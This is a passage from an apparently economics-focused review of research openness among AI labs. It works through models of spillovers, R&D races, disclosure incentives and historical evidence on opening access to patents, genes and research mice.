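This is the clearest case of openness making a research community worse, but it applies in few circumstances. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with groups of 4 to 100 researchers, different amounts of data and larger differences between the methods. Less communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time and the two methods were nearly equal. In Zollman's simulations, the success rates were 50% and 50.1%, so choosing the wrong method would mean one fewer success per thousand attempts. When the better method was easier to recognise, isolation only slowed everyone down. There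 are few frontier labs, but a finding important enough to affect the race probably makes a much larger difference than one success in a thousand.

The effect of sharing also depends on how researchers use what they see. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) found that faster sharing could help or hurt on the same type of problem. It helped when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. We therefore can't infer from the number of labs alone that publication would lead them all to the same mistake.

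Mladenovic and colleagues allow gains to be negative in their formal definitions. But if all gains are positive or zero and each lab's own research stays the same, no release can reduce total progress. The conclusion that everyone should open follows from these two assumptions, so the model isn't evidence against the worry that openness discourages research. In the three-lab example, requiring every lab to open would push total progress below the equilibrium level of 293 if the labs responded by cutting their own research by more than 27 points in total.

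## Adding the effect of openness on research effort

In the three-lab example, a rule that made every lab open would add 27 points to total progress if the labs did as much research as before. Economists have long argued about whether they would, and the answer in their models depends on what a lab earns from its research and what others do with the research once it is public.

### Why sharing can discourage research

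Suppose a training method costs $100 million to develop. If only its inventor has the method, the inventor earns $130 million from it and customers get benefits worth another $70 million. If every lab has it, competition pushes the price down, so the inventor earns $60 million and customers get $240 million. Once the method exists, publishing it raises the total benefit from $200 million to $300 million. But a lab that expects to have to publish would spend $100 million to earn $60 million, so it won't develop the method and nobody will benefit.

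Basic ideas are public goods, so a firm without some market power can't collect the value of the ideas it produces. Bostrom credits this argument to Schumpeter and to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Bostrom expected only a small short-term gain from spreading existing AI research, because much of it was already public.

According to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*, Schumpeter never made clear whether he thought innovation comes from monopoly itself or from the hope of gaining one, and most economists hold the second view. If the hope of future profit drives research, a single unexpected release of last year's method does little harm unless labs conclude that they will have to release next year's too. If labs instead pay for new research out of current profits, even one unexpected release can reduce that research.

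Some incentives to do research remain under openness. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor may have an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing. In the example, if a few months' head start earned the inventor another $50 million, the method would bring in $110 million and be worth developing. A firm may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that profits from finding a way to reach its own difficult ore deposits, even if other mines copy the technique. AI labs with large data centres are in a similar position, because a cheaper way to run models makes their chips more productive even if others use it too.

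### When free products replace paid ones

Openness can reduce research even if nobody is forced to share. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models an economy in which philanthropists invent new products and give the designs away, while commercial firms continue to invent for profit. Growth does not necessarily rise, even though the philanthropists' work costs the rest of the economy nothing and every new product makes the next one cheaper to invent.

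Anyone can make a product from a free design, so competition brings its price down to the cost of production, while commercial products sell at a markup. Consumers shift some of their spending to the cheaper products, so each commercial invention earns less and firms do less research. Growth always rises at first, because the free products arrive immediately. In the long run, it can fall below its original rate if the lost commercial inventions outnumber the free ones.

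Saint-Paul finds that a small amount of free invention always lowers long-run growth if commercial markups are below 70%. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the markup is about 43% and growth without philanthropists is 1% a year. By the paper's formula, adding philanthropists equal to a thousandth of the workforce would lower growth to about 0.96%. Welfare also falls, even though the gains come before the losses.

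Kiema (2005), in *Open Source Products as Nonproprietary Innovations in Endogenous Growth Theory*, finds that the result holds whether new products are added to old ones or replace them. But Kiema points out that employees and students in the software industry write much open-source software. If researchers enjoy making free inventions in their spare time, growth rises for plausible parameter values, provided that research doesn't depend too heavily on capital. That condition is easier to meet for a software library than for a frontier model, which requires enormous amounts of computing power.

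The crowding-out argument applies best to finished products. A free chat model can take customers from a paid one, as Saint-Paul's free products do, but a paper on a training method mostly gives other labs something to build on. Bostrom similarly thinks voluntary openness probably speeds progress, provided the research is theoretical or improves a process and doesn't produce a direct competitor to a commercial product.

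A free model that competes directly with paid ones may discourage new competitors without slowing the leading lab, provided it is worse than the leader's current model. Suppose a customer would pay for a lab's model only what it is worth above the best free model. The leader's current model is worth 10 to the customer, its planned next model 14 and the free model 6, so upgrading would raise the leader's revenue from 4 to 8. If the free model improves to 8, upgrading would raise revenue from 2 to 6, which is still a gain of 4. If the free model improves to 12, the current model earns nothing and the upgrade brings in only 2. A lab with no product yet is affected more, because the most it could earn from a model worth 14 falls from 8 to 6 and then to 2 as the free model improves.

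### Two firms that choose how much research to do

Each of these arguments covers only one effect of openness, either spreading knowledge or discouraging research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models both effects, so we can calculate which is larger.

Two firms make the same product. Each first chooses its research effort x, then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers a firm's own cost per item by 1 and its rival's by β, the spillover. At β = 0 the firms learn nothing from each other, and at β = 1 each learns everything the other discovers. Each firm's progress is the fall in its cost per item, which is x + βx if both firms make the same effort. Research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

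In this example, the price falls by 1 for each extra item sold (b = 1), the highest price anyone would pay is 10 above the initial production cost (a − A = 10), and γ = 2. Firm i then sells

qᵢ = (10 + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ) / 3

A unit of research raises the firm's sales by 2/3 because its own costs fall, and lowers them by β/3 because its rival's costs fall too. The more the rival learns, the less the firm gains from research. A firm's profit is qᵢ² − xᵢ². It stops adding research when another unit would cost as much as it earned. With both firms making the same effort, this happens when

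(2/9)(2 − β)(10 + (1 + β)x) = 2x

Solving for x gives

x = 10(2 − β) / (9 − (2 − β)(1 + β))

which agrees with the general formula in the 1988 paper. The table also shows what happens if the firms agree on their research effort to maximise their combined profit but still compete for customers.

| Spillover β | Effort per firm, chosen separately | Progress per firm | Effort per firm, chosen jointly | Progress per firm |
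|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

When the firms choose their research effort separately, progress rises as sharing increases from none to half, then falls back to its level under secrecy as sharing becomes full. At full sharing, each firm does half as much research as under secrecy and learns an equal amount from its rival. In the model, progress depends on the spillover β only through (2 − β)(1 + β), which is 2 at β = 0 and β = 1 and highest at β = 0.5. The same symmetry holds with more than two identical firms.

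Full secrecy and full sharing lead to the same progress and the same production costs, so the firms' customers are equally well off under both. But each firm spends about 2.0 on research under full sharing, compared with 8.2 under full secrecy. The combined surplus of customers and firms is therefore higher under full sharing, at 69.4 instead of 57.1.

If the firms choose their effort jointly, each takes account of how its research affects the other. With full sharing, research lowers both firms' costs equally, so they do much more of it. Each makes an effort of 4 and progress reaches 8. (The initial production cost has to be at least 8, because costs can't fall below zero.) Each firm's profit rises from 16.3 to 20, so both want the agreement without a subsidy. But the agreement has to be binding, because each firm would profit from doing less research while the other kept its promise.

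Without any sharing, joint choice has the opposite effect. A firm's research then affects its rival only by taking business from it, so firms that make an agreement both do less. Research agreements raise effort in this model only when the spillover is above one half. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, corrected part of the 1988 paper's ranking for small spillovers. When spillovers are small, separate firms do more research than firms that cooperate. The figures for β = 0 agree with the correction.

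Complete cooperation can produce still more progress but leave society worse off. If firms that share everything also agree on how much to sell, as a merged company would, each makes an effort of 5 and total progress reaches 10. But they sell 10 items instead of 12 to keep the price up, and the combined surplus falls from 112 to 100.

None of the three arrangements produces as much research as would be best for society. At β = 0, the best effort is 3.33 per firm, compared with the 2.86 that separate firms choose. At β = 0.5, it is 8.57. At full sharing the formula has no finite answer, because more research is always worthwhile until production costs nothing. (The condition for a maximum printed in the 1988 paper is too weak to rule this case out.)

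#### One firm opening alone

The 1988 model gives both firms the same spillover, as might happen if one rule applied to all labs. It can also cover the case where only one firm publishes. Suppose each firm first decides whether to publish everything or nothing, and then both see the decisions and choose their research effort. With the same numbers as before, the profits are as follows (A's first).

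| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays closed** | 10.2, 10.2 | 23.0, 4.1 |
| **A opens** | 4.1, 23.0 | 16.3, 16.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one at the start of this reference, but total progress is 5.71 in all four cells. If A opens alone, it cuts its effort from 2.86 to 0.71 because B benefits so much from A's effort. B raises its effort to 4.29 because its lower costs let it sell more, which makes further savings more valuable. B's progress rises to 5, but A's falls to 0.71. If we held effort fixed, A's release would appear to add 2.86 points of progress, when it adds nothing to the total.

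This exact cancellation depends on the model's simple equations, but it shows why an analyst can't judge a release by the gain to others alone. Rivals may also do more research after a release, as firm B does because it receives something it can use. Saint-Paul's firms do less because free products take their customers.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin describe their analysis as very partial. An important simplification is that the two firms never discover the same thing, so everything a firm learns from its rival adds to its own progress. If most of their results overlap, sharing adds less than the table shows. But sharing early could also help firms avoid duplicating work, a benefit the model leaves out.

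Some research also spreads without being released. In the 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that general, early-stage research is harder to keep private than work on a specific application. If half of a lab's basic findings leak anyway, publishing the rest moves β from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which reduces progress in this model.

### When inventions build on each other

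The two-firm model has only one round of research. In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) argue that the usual conclusions can change when each invention makes the next one possible. A firm that lets a rival copy it loses some current profit, but the rival may then make the discovery the firm needs for its next product.

Suppose research costs nothing and each invention is worth v. A firm working alone has a 50% chance of success. If two firms try different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Each firm can copy the other's success, so they split the value equally. For a single invention, a firm is better off alone, because it expects 0.5v instead of 0.375v.

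Now suppose that each success makes another invention possible and a failure ends the sequence. The average number of inventions is then the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for a firm working alone and 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 for two firms. The first firm gets half the value of three inventions, or 1.5v, instead of v, so both it and society gain from the copying.

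In general, when research is free and the firms split the value equally, a firm gains from having an imitator if

p₂ > 2p₁ / (1 + p₁)

where p₁ is one firm's chance of success and p₂ is the chance that at least one of two firms succeeds. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.67, so a p₂ of 0.75 is high enough. The condition always holds if the firms' chances of success are independent. It can fail if they follow similar approaches and tend to fail together. If p₂ were only 0.6, two firms would make 1.5 inventions on average, and the first firm's half would be worth 0.75v, less than it would earn alone. Labs that all train similar models on similar data may be closer to this second case.

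Competition must also leave the firms enough profit. In the example with three inventions, the first firm is better off with an imitator only if it keeps more than a third of the inventions' value. Bessen and Maskin assume that newcomers need specialised skills or equipment, or that copying takes time. If anyone could copy an invention instantly and at no cost, profits would disappear and the argument would fail.

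When inventions build on one another and firms have no protection from copying, firms still do no more research than is best for society, and may do less. A firm that can copy has some reason to wait while its rival pays for the research. But under Bessen and Maskin's assumptions, firms are less likely to invest too little than with a single invention, because research that succeeds today also makes future profits possible.

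A closed lab that sells access to its findings can fail to get the same benefits if it doesn't know how much further research would cost the buyer, as Bessen and Maskin explain. Suppose nine out of ten possible buyers can do the next piece of research cheaply. The seller makes more money by charging a fee that only those nine can afford than by lowering it for everyone to attract the tenth. The tenth buyer then doesn't do the research, although it might have been worthwhile for society. In *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks*, Saint-Paul (2003) finds that firms may make their inventions public because they expect to benefit from each other's improvements.

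These benefits are profits, so they would not persuade labs that care only about their lead, as the labs in the game by Mladenovic and colleagues do. If two labs each gain from three shared inventions, neither gets further ahead of the other. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest when AI labs care about the size of the market and weakest when they expect one winner to take all of it.

### When full publication slows a dangerous race

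The models so far treat extra research as good for society unless it costs too much. In the race model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, by contrast, research adds to a danger that all labs share. Each of three labs divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and services for customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so a lab that does less capability research serves more customers.

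The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe during this period destroys all three labs' stakes. Safety knowledge grows month by month, so slower labs are better prepared when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at each level, which is itself dangerous.

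A lab accepts another month of delay if it removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, in which one percentage point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe when the total is small. A racing lab demands a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points per month of delay, which comes from this sum:

(3 × 0.25) + 7.5 ≈ 8.3

The 0.25 is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving future profits one month later. The sum multiplies it by 3 because each lab's system contributes only a third of the industry's danger, while the lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier. The 7.5 represents a lab's better chance of winning the commercial prize when it is ahead.

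As explained earlier, full, immediate publication ends the contest, which removes the 7.5. It also removes the multiplication by 3, because each lab's research now contributes a third of everyone's progress as well as a third of the danger. A lab then accepts a month of delay in exchange for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
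|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, but findings stay private | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Full, immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. In another version, racing carries a 25% risk, while coordinated labs spend 0.72% of their computing power on research and face a risk of about 4%. Their takeoff lasts about 48 months by the model's formula, and full publication would produce the same pace. The risk still falls, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

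Real labs seem unlikely to cut capability research to less than a thousandth of their computing power. The figure is this low partly because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers during takeoff. A real lab could use better AI models to attract customers long before the end of takeoff, which would give it a reason to do more research even if it had no prospect of leading.

The model also assumes that a lab pays no separate cost for its research. This explains why full publication gives the same result as a joint decision here, but a very different result in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. There, each firm pays for its own research and shares the results, so it leaves some of the work to its rival. If Gan's labs also had to pay for research, they would have the same incentive, and full publication could make them progress more slowly than they would choose to together.

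That coordinated pace maximises the labs' joint payoff, not social welfare. The labs' combined stake, calculated as the chance of survival times the discount for delay, is worth about 24% of its full value when they race and 79% under full publication. The calculation leaves out customers who must wait longer for better AI, and everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. Including the customers would favour a faster pace than the one in the table, and including those harmed by a catastrophe would favour a slower one.

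Whether publication helps or hurts in this model depends on the welfare measure. After 18 months, racing labs that have avoided catastrophe have completed the takeoff, while labs that publish everything have covered only about 1% of the same range of capability. If we measure total progress at that point and ignore the danger, publication is a huge loss. But publication is better if we count only progress that people survive to use, because by month 69 labs that publish have a 94% chance of having completed the takeoff safely, compared with 25% for labs that race.

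With real releases, some of the contest between labs would remain. Under the model's formula, if a lab publishes each finding three months late and so keeps a three-month lead, its odds of winning against a given rival are about 1.25 to 1. Partial openness could be worse for safety than either full openness or full secrecy if it helps every lab advance but still lets each gain a lead worth racing for.

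## Predicting whether labs share intermediate results

A lab can publish a finding immediately or wait until it has used the finding to reach a larger goal. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one, and another team built the first working laser. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, suggests that Schawlow and Townes lost the race partly because their paper spurred on other teams. Their theory was an intermediate result, as is a training method that is a step toward a more capable AI model.

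### A contract to share everything

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "communist norm" among scientists, under which findings belong to the whole community. In surveys that Heesen cites, more than 90% of scientists recognise this norm. But scientists also follow a priority rule, which gives credit only to whoever publishes first. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2015) argues that this rule rewards scientists for publishing a finished discovery at once, but also for keeping everything that leads up to it secret.

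Strevens nevertheless thinks that self-interested scientists would sign a contract to share, because sharing can speed everyone up without changing who wins. Suppose team A would finish in 10 months and team B in 14. Team A still finishes first if sharing saves each team 4 months (6 and 10) or halves the time each needs (5 and 7).

A gains from the contract because projects can fail. In the next example, A has a 70% chance of ever making the discovery working alone, and B independently has a 40% chance. If both would succeed, A makes it first 75% of the time.

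| | A would succeed | B would succeed | A is first if both would | A wins | B wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 70% | 40% | 75% | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Sharing keeps A's advantage | 80% | 60% | 75% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Sharing lets B draw level | 80% | 60% | 50% | 56% | 36% | 8% |

In the second row, both teams do better than under secrecy, so both would sign. In the third row, the discovery is just as likely, but A's chance of winning falls from 63% to 56%, so A refuses. The argument fails when sharing helps one team much more than another. The leader in the earlier three-lab example faced this problem, since its release would have given the follower twice as much as it gave the leader.

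The stronger team might sign a contract that let it share less. Strevens doubts that such contracts are practical, because the teams would have to agree on how to measure a unit of information. Even a simple contract needs enforcement, because without it the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Credit for each stage

Heesen argues that scientists often don't need a contract to share intermediate results, because they can claim credit for them. In his game, teams work through the stages of a project in a fixed order. A team that finishes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next stage. If it publishes later, it gets credit for every stage it has finished that nobody else has published.

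Suppose two equally fast teams are working on a problem with two equally hard stages. A team working alone needs one unit of time per stage on average, and each team is equally likely to finish its current stage first, whichever stages they are on. The credit is c₁ for stage one and c₂ for stage two. Team A has just finished stage one, and team B immediately publishes whatever it finishes.

If A publishes, it gets c₁ and has an even chance of winning c₂:

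publish = c₁ + c₂/2

If A hides its result, it has an even chance of finishing stage two before B finishes stage one, in which case it takes all the credit. Otherwise B publishes stage one, takes c₁, and the two teams race for c₂:

hide = (c₁ + c₂)/2 + c₂/4

Publishing is more rewarding if c₁ is greater than half of c₂, that is, if stage two carries less than two thirds of the total credit.

| Stage two's share of the credit | A's expected share if it publishes | A's expected share if it hides |
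|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 73.75% |

The threshold is the same if B hides its results too, provided that neither team can see which stage the other has reached.

If both teams publish, two teams are working on each stage, so each stage takes half a unit of time on average and the project takes 1 unit. If both hide their results, one team finishes stage one after half a unit on average, and the next success comes half a unit later. Half the time, that success is the slower team finishing stage one, and the project then needs another half unit. The average is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 units.

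Each team expects half the credit whether both publish or both hide, so the 25% delay doesn't reduce either team's expected credit. Heesen points out that direct competitors benefit when a scientist withholds a result, while people on neighbouring projects lose. He proposes using this to test whether scientists share because of a contract or for credit. The contract theory predicts that direct competitors will complain most about secrecy, while the credit theory predicts that the complaints will come from people on neighbouring projects.

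Heesen's general condition is that no later stage earns more credit for its difficulty than an earlier one. Immediate publication by everyone is then the only equilibrium, for any number of teams and stages, as he proves in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017). Banerjee and colleagues had already shown in 2014 that publication can be an equilibrium under a weaker condition, which gives the two-thirds threshold above. Applied to other two-stage races, their condition gives these limits for a team whose rivals all publish:

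| Race | Largest share stage two can carry before hiding pays |
|---|---|
| Two equal teams | 67% |
| Five equal teams | 83% |
| A team three times as fast as its only rival | 57% |
| A team a third as fast as its only rival | 80% |
| Two equal teams, with stage two taking a third as long as stage one | 40% |

A team has more reason to publish when it has more rivals, because one of them is likely to claim stage one before the team has finished stage two in secret. A fast team starts hiding sooner than a slow one, consistent with the earlier finding that labs that are behind tend to open first. A team also has more reason to hide when the final stage is short, since it can finish before anyone catches up. In Heesen's example of a short final stage, where both stages earn equal credit, a team that hides while its rival publishes raises its expected credit only from 16 to 17 units out of 32.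 Both teams then hide, each is back at 16, and the project takes about 19% longer.

Teams can learn to share without calculating which option is better. Heesen also considers teams that repeat the game, occasionally try the other option, and keep it if it earned them more credit. When the credit for an intermediate result matches its difficulty, these teams end up sharing almost all the time.

Heesen's explanation covers only results large enough to publish. Details of a failed training run, or the settings that made the next one work, might save a rival weeks but would earn little credit. His remedy is to give credit for smaller contributions, but teams might then prefer small publishable steps to harder projects. Llambias and Murphy (2026), in *Research Races*, find that high patent fees can be useful because they discourage firms from splitting up an innovation and encourage them to keep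 developing it.

### Why a larger prize can slow innovation

Scientific credit can't be sold, but a firm can license an intermediate result to its rival. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, ask when a firm would do so. In their model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to succeed wins a fixed prize. Each firm can use an old technology or look for a new one that makes development faster. For COVID-19 vaccines, the old technology was the viral vector and the new one was mRNA.

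A firm that discovers the new technology can conceal it, or patent it and offer its rival a licence. If it applies for a patent and the rival has already made the same discovery in secret, the rival can appeal. With probability β the appeal succeeds and both firms may use the technology. A firm that conceals its discovery therefore never loses the right to use it when β is 1, but when β is 0, a rival that patents first can make it pay.

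This example puts invented numbers into their formulas. The old technology takes 6 years on average to produce the product. Finding the new technology takes 3 years, and developing the product with it takes 1 more. Each firm spends $100 million a year, and β is 1. One firm has just discovered the new technology, and its rival hasn't.

| Prize | Joint saving from a licence | Rival's gain from knowing it is behind | Discoverer's profit if it patents | Discoverer's profit if it conceals |
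|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion | $75 million | $25 million | $1.10 billion | $1.05 billion |
| $4.1 billion | $75 million | $75 million | $3.50 billion | $3.50 billion |
| $9.7 billion | $75 million | $175 million | $8.30 billion | $8.40 billion |

A licence shortens the rest of the race from about 0.88 years to 0.5, which saves the two firms $75 million in research costs between them. But the rival also learns from the patent that it is behind. A rival that knows this tries to win quickly with the old technology instead of continuing to search for a new one that the other firm already has. This better option raises what the rival can get by refusing the licence, so the discoverer has to charge less. The larger the prize, the more this costs the discoverer, while the saving stays at $75 million. When the prize is above $4.1 billion, the discoverer earns more by concealing its discovery.

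Without protection for prior users, the rival might patent the discovery first, so concealing it would be worth only about $7.5 billion at the largest prize. The firm would then patent whatever the size of the prize. It therefore conceals the discovery only when the prize is large and prior users have strong protection.

The speed of innovation first rises and then falls with the prize. If the prize is too small, the firms do no research. At intermediate prizes they share the new technology, and the whole race in the example takes 2 years on average. At larger prizes they conceal it, and the race takes about 2.4 years. The model fixes each firm's research budget, so a larger prize cannot increase research. If it could, the extra research might make up for the lost sharing.

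The result also assumes that firms don't care when they are paid. If they discounted future money by 6% a year or more, a larger prize would make winning sooner worth more to them, and in this example they would patent at any prize. High stakes are therefore a reason to expect secrecy mainly when the race is short or the firms are patient. But Kim and Poggi cite similar results from a different model by Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in which rivals can copy a disclosed finding and a high reward for the final discovery can lead firms to withhold intermediate findings.

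### How well the models fit AI labs

Heesen's game clearly predicts that a lab will hide intermediate results if it expects most of its reward from one final system, such as an AI that can do AI research better than people. If that system carries 95% of the reward in the two-team example, a lab's expected share of the reward is about 74% if it hides its first result and 53% if it publishes. The prediction is much less clear for a lab that expects to sell a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, because there is no final stage that carries most of the reward.

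Labs already earn money from their intermediate results, but they don't have to publish to do so. A lab can put a new training method into a product and keep the method secret, whereas a team in Heesen's game gets its credit by publishing. So c₁ should include only the part of a lab's reward that depends on publication, such as reputation or easier recruitment. That part may be small even when the product sells well.

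The priority rule also gives AI labs less incentive to share. In Heesen's game, a team that hides a result may get nothing for it if someone else publishes first. An AI lab that is beaten to publication loses the credit for the discovery but can still use the method and sell the resulting model, so it risks less by waiting. A likely leak still weakens the case for secrecy, as explained earlier.

In Kim and Poggi's model, sharing depends on a licence fee, which an open release doesn't bring in. In their example with a $4.1 billion prize, a firm expects a profit of $3.5 billion if it licenses or conceals its technology, but would expect only $2 billion if it gave the technology away. Outsiders' contributions would have to be worth $1.5 billion to the firm to close that gap. If AI labs rarely use patents to stop one another from using a training method, concealment is also safe for them, as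 it is in the model when β is close to 1.

Strevens's contract probably suits safety findings better than capability findings. A better test for dangerous behaviour helps every lab but may have little effect on which lab is ahead. Labs have more reason to withhold a safety method that also makes a model more useful to customers, since sharing it could help a rival overtake them.

### What a disclosure tells rivals

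News of a lab's progress can affect its rivals even without technical detail. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's report that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Earlier work mostly studied disclosures meant to discourage a rival, as in the patent races described above. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004), a leader's disclosure can discourage its rival by showing that the leader is committed to the project, even though the findings help the rival. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) finds that a firm has a reason to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one. Ding also describes a 2026 paper by Shao, Wu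 and Zhang in which disclosing a milestone encourages rivals by showing that the goal is feasible, but also discourages them by showing that the firm is further ahead. Firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

Disclosure can also change as a race goes on. Song and Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, study a two-stage race in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is. Firms that solve it early disclose the solution, those that solve it later withhold it, and those that haven't solved it eventually give up. One early publication is therefore weak evidence that a lab will keep publishing.

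Ding's own model is about a lab that wants to warn people about a danger. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix them. The announcement also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding says we can't tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its plans in response.

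The warning in the model is more limited than Anthropic's because it proves that a danger exists without directly revealing how advanced the lab is or how to build the system. The rival can still infer that the lab is more likely to be advanced, since advanced labs are more likely to discover dangers. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with evidence of a danger are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if the chance of facing an advanced lab is above 60%. If every lab with evidence had to report it, the rival would speed up after every report.

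When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs withhold them more often than other labs because they have a valuable lead to lose. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced labs with evidence issue a warning, compared with 28% of other labs. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab is then exactly 60%. At that probability the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

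These warnings still reduce the risk of an accident by 0.024 percentage points because they let others prepare. Larger rewards for reporting lead to more warnings but also make the rival speed up more often. In a version with higher rewards, the rival speeds up every time, and the warnings increase the risk by 0.077 percentage points. If a lab gets no outside reward and warns only to avoid an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk on average, because a lab that wouldn't benefit overall would stay silent. This reduction is no longer guaranteed if a warning protects the lab's own users while a faster race endangers other people.

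A confidential channel to defenders, such as the companies that maintain the affected software, lets advanced labs report without alerting the rival. When one is added to the first version, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 points. Who receives disclosures can therefore matter more than how many there are. In a related result, *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) concludes that when firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project, policies that promote disclosure by all firms equally may backfire, especially if competition is severe.

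Keeping progress secret can also undermine labs' efforts to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace partly because each can see and respond if the other races ahead. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes breaking the pace more tempting. Labs that want to keep such an agreement therefore have a reason to show one another their progress, even if they never share their methods.

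## Measuring the effects of openness in past technologies

The models don't establish how much others gain from a release or how much research effort changes. Comparing published results with secret ones won't reveal either, because labs choose what to publish. If they keep their best methods secret, the methods they do publish may lead to little further work, even if publication helps a lot. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a court, a government or a funding agency changed access to research for reasons that had little to do with its quality.

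Suppose a court opens one group of inventions, and the number of papers that build on them rises from 100 to 150 a year. Over the same period, papers building on a similar group that stayed closed rise from 100 to 120 a year. Without the court's decision, the first group would probably have risen to 120 too, so the estimated effect is 30 more papers a year, an increase of 25% over 120. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

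The calculation picks up shifts between topics as well as increases in research. If the ruling had only led researchers to write ten papers about the open group instead of the closed one, the counts would have been 130 and 110. The calculation would then give an effect of 20 papers, even though the total stayed at 240. Total progress can therefore rise by less than such estimates suggest.

### Opening results that already existed

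The race to sequence the human genome left some genes open to everyone and others restricted for up to two years. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its sequences online within 24 hours. Its private competitor, Celera, let anyone view its 2001 draft, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Drug companies paid millions of dollars a year for the data, even though everyone knew the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

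Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value. After Williams adjusted for earlier research on each gene, Celera's restrictions appeared to reduce later research and testing by about 20% to 30%.

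Williams's cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene didn't predict which year the project sequenced it. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers each year, but scientists still knew less about the second group. Williams couldn't rule out that the extra year of restriction had permanently set research on those genes back by a full year.

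These estimates take Celera's work as given. The company might never have entered the race without the prospect of selling its data, and after it entered, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003. If Celera's entry made the whole genome available earlier, that could outweigh the research lost on 6% of genes. Williams measures the gain to others from opening a result, but not how a rule requiring openness would have affected the effort put into sequencing.

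A study of laboratory mice does look at effort. The chemical company DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice, and in the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made the mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research using these mice with research using mice that the agreements didn't cover. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to papers on the opened mice rose by 20% to 40%. New researchers entered the field and tried more varied lines of work. The study found no drop in the number of new engineered mice created. That is reassuring about academics, who gain credit when others build on their work, but a company that depended on selling mice might have responded differently.

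The largest release came from an antitrust case. In 1956 the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, agreed to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge. These made up 1.3% of all US patents then in force. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited them. Citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total, over the first five years. The published version (2020) compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents that didn't belong to Bell.

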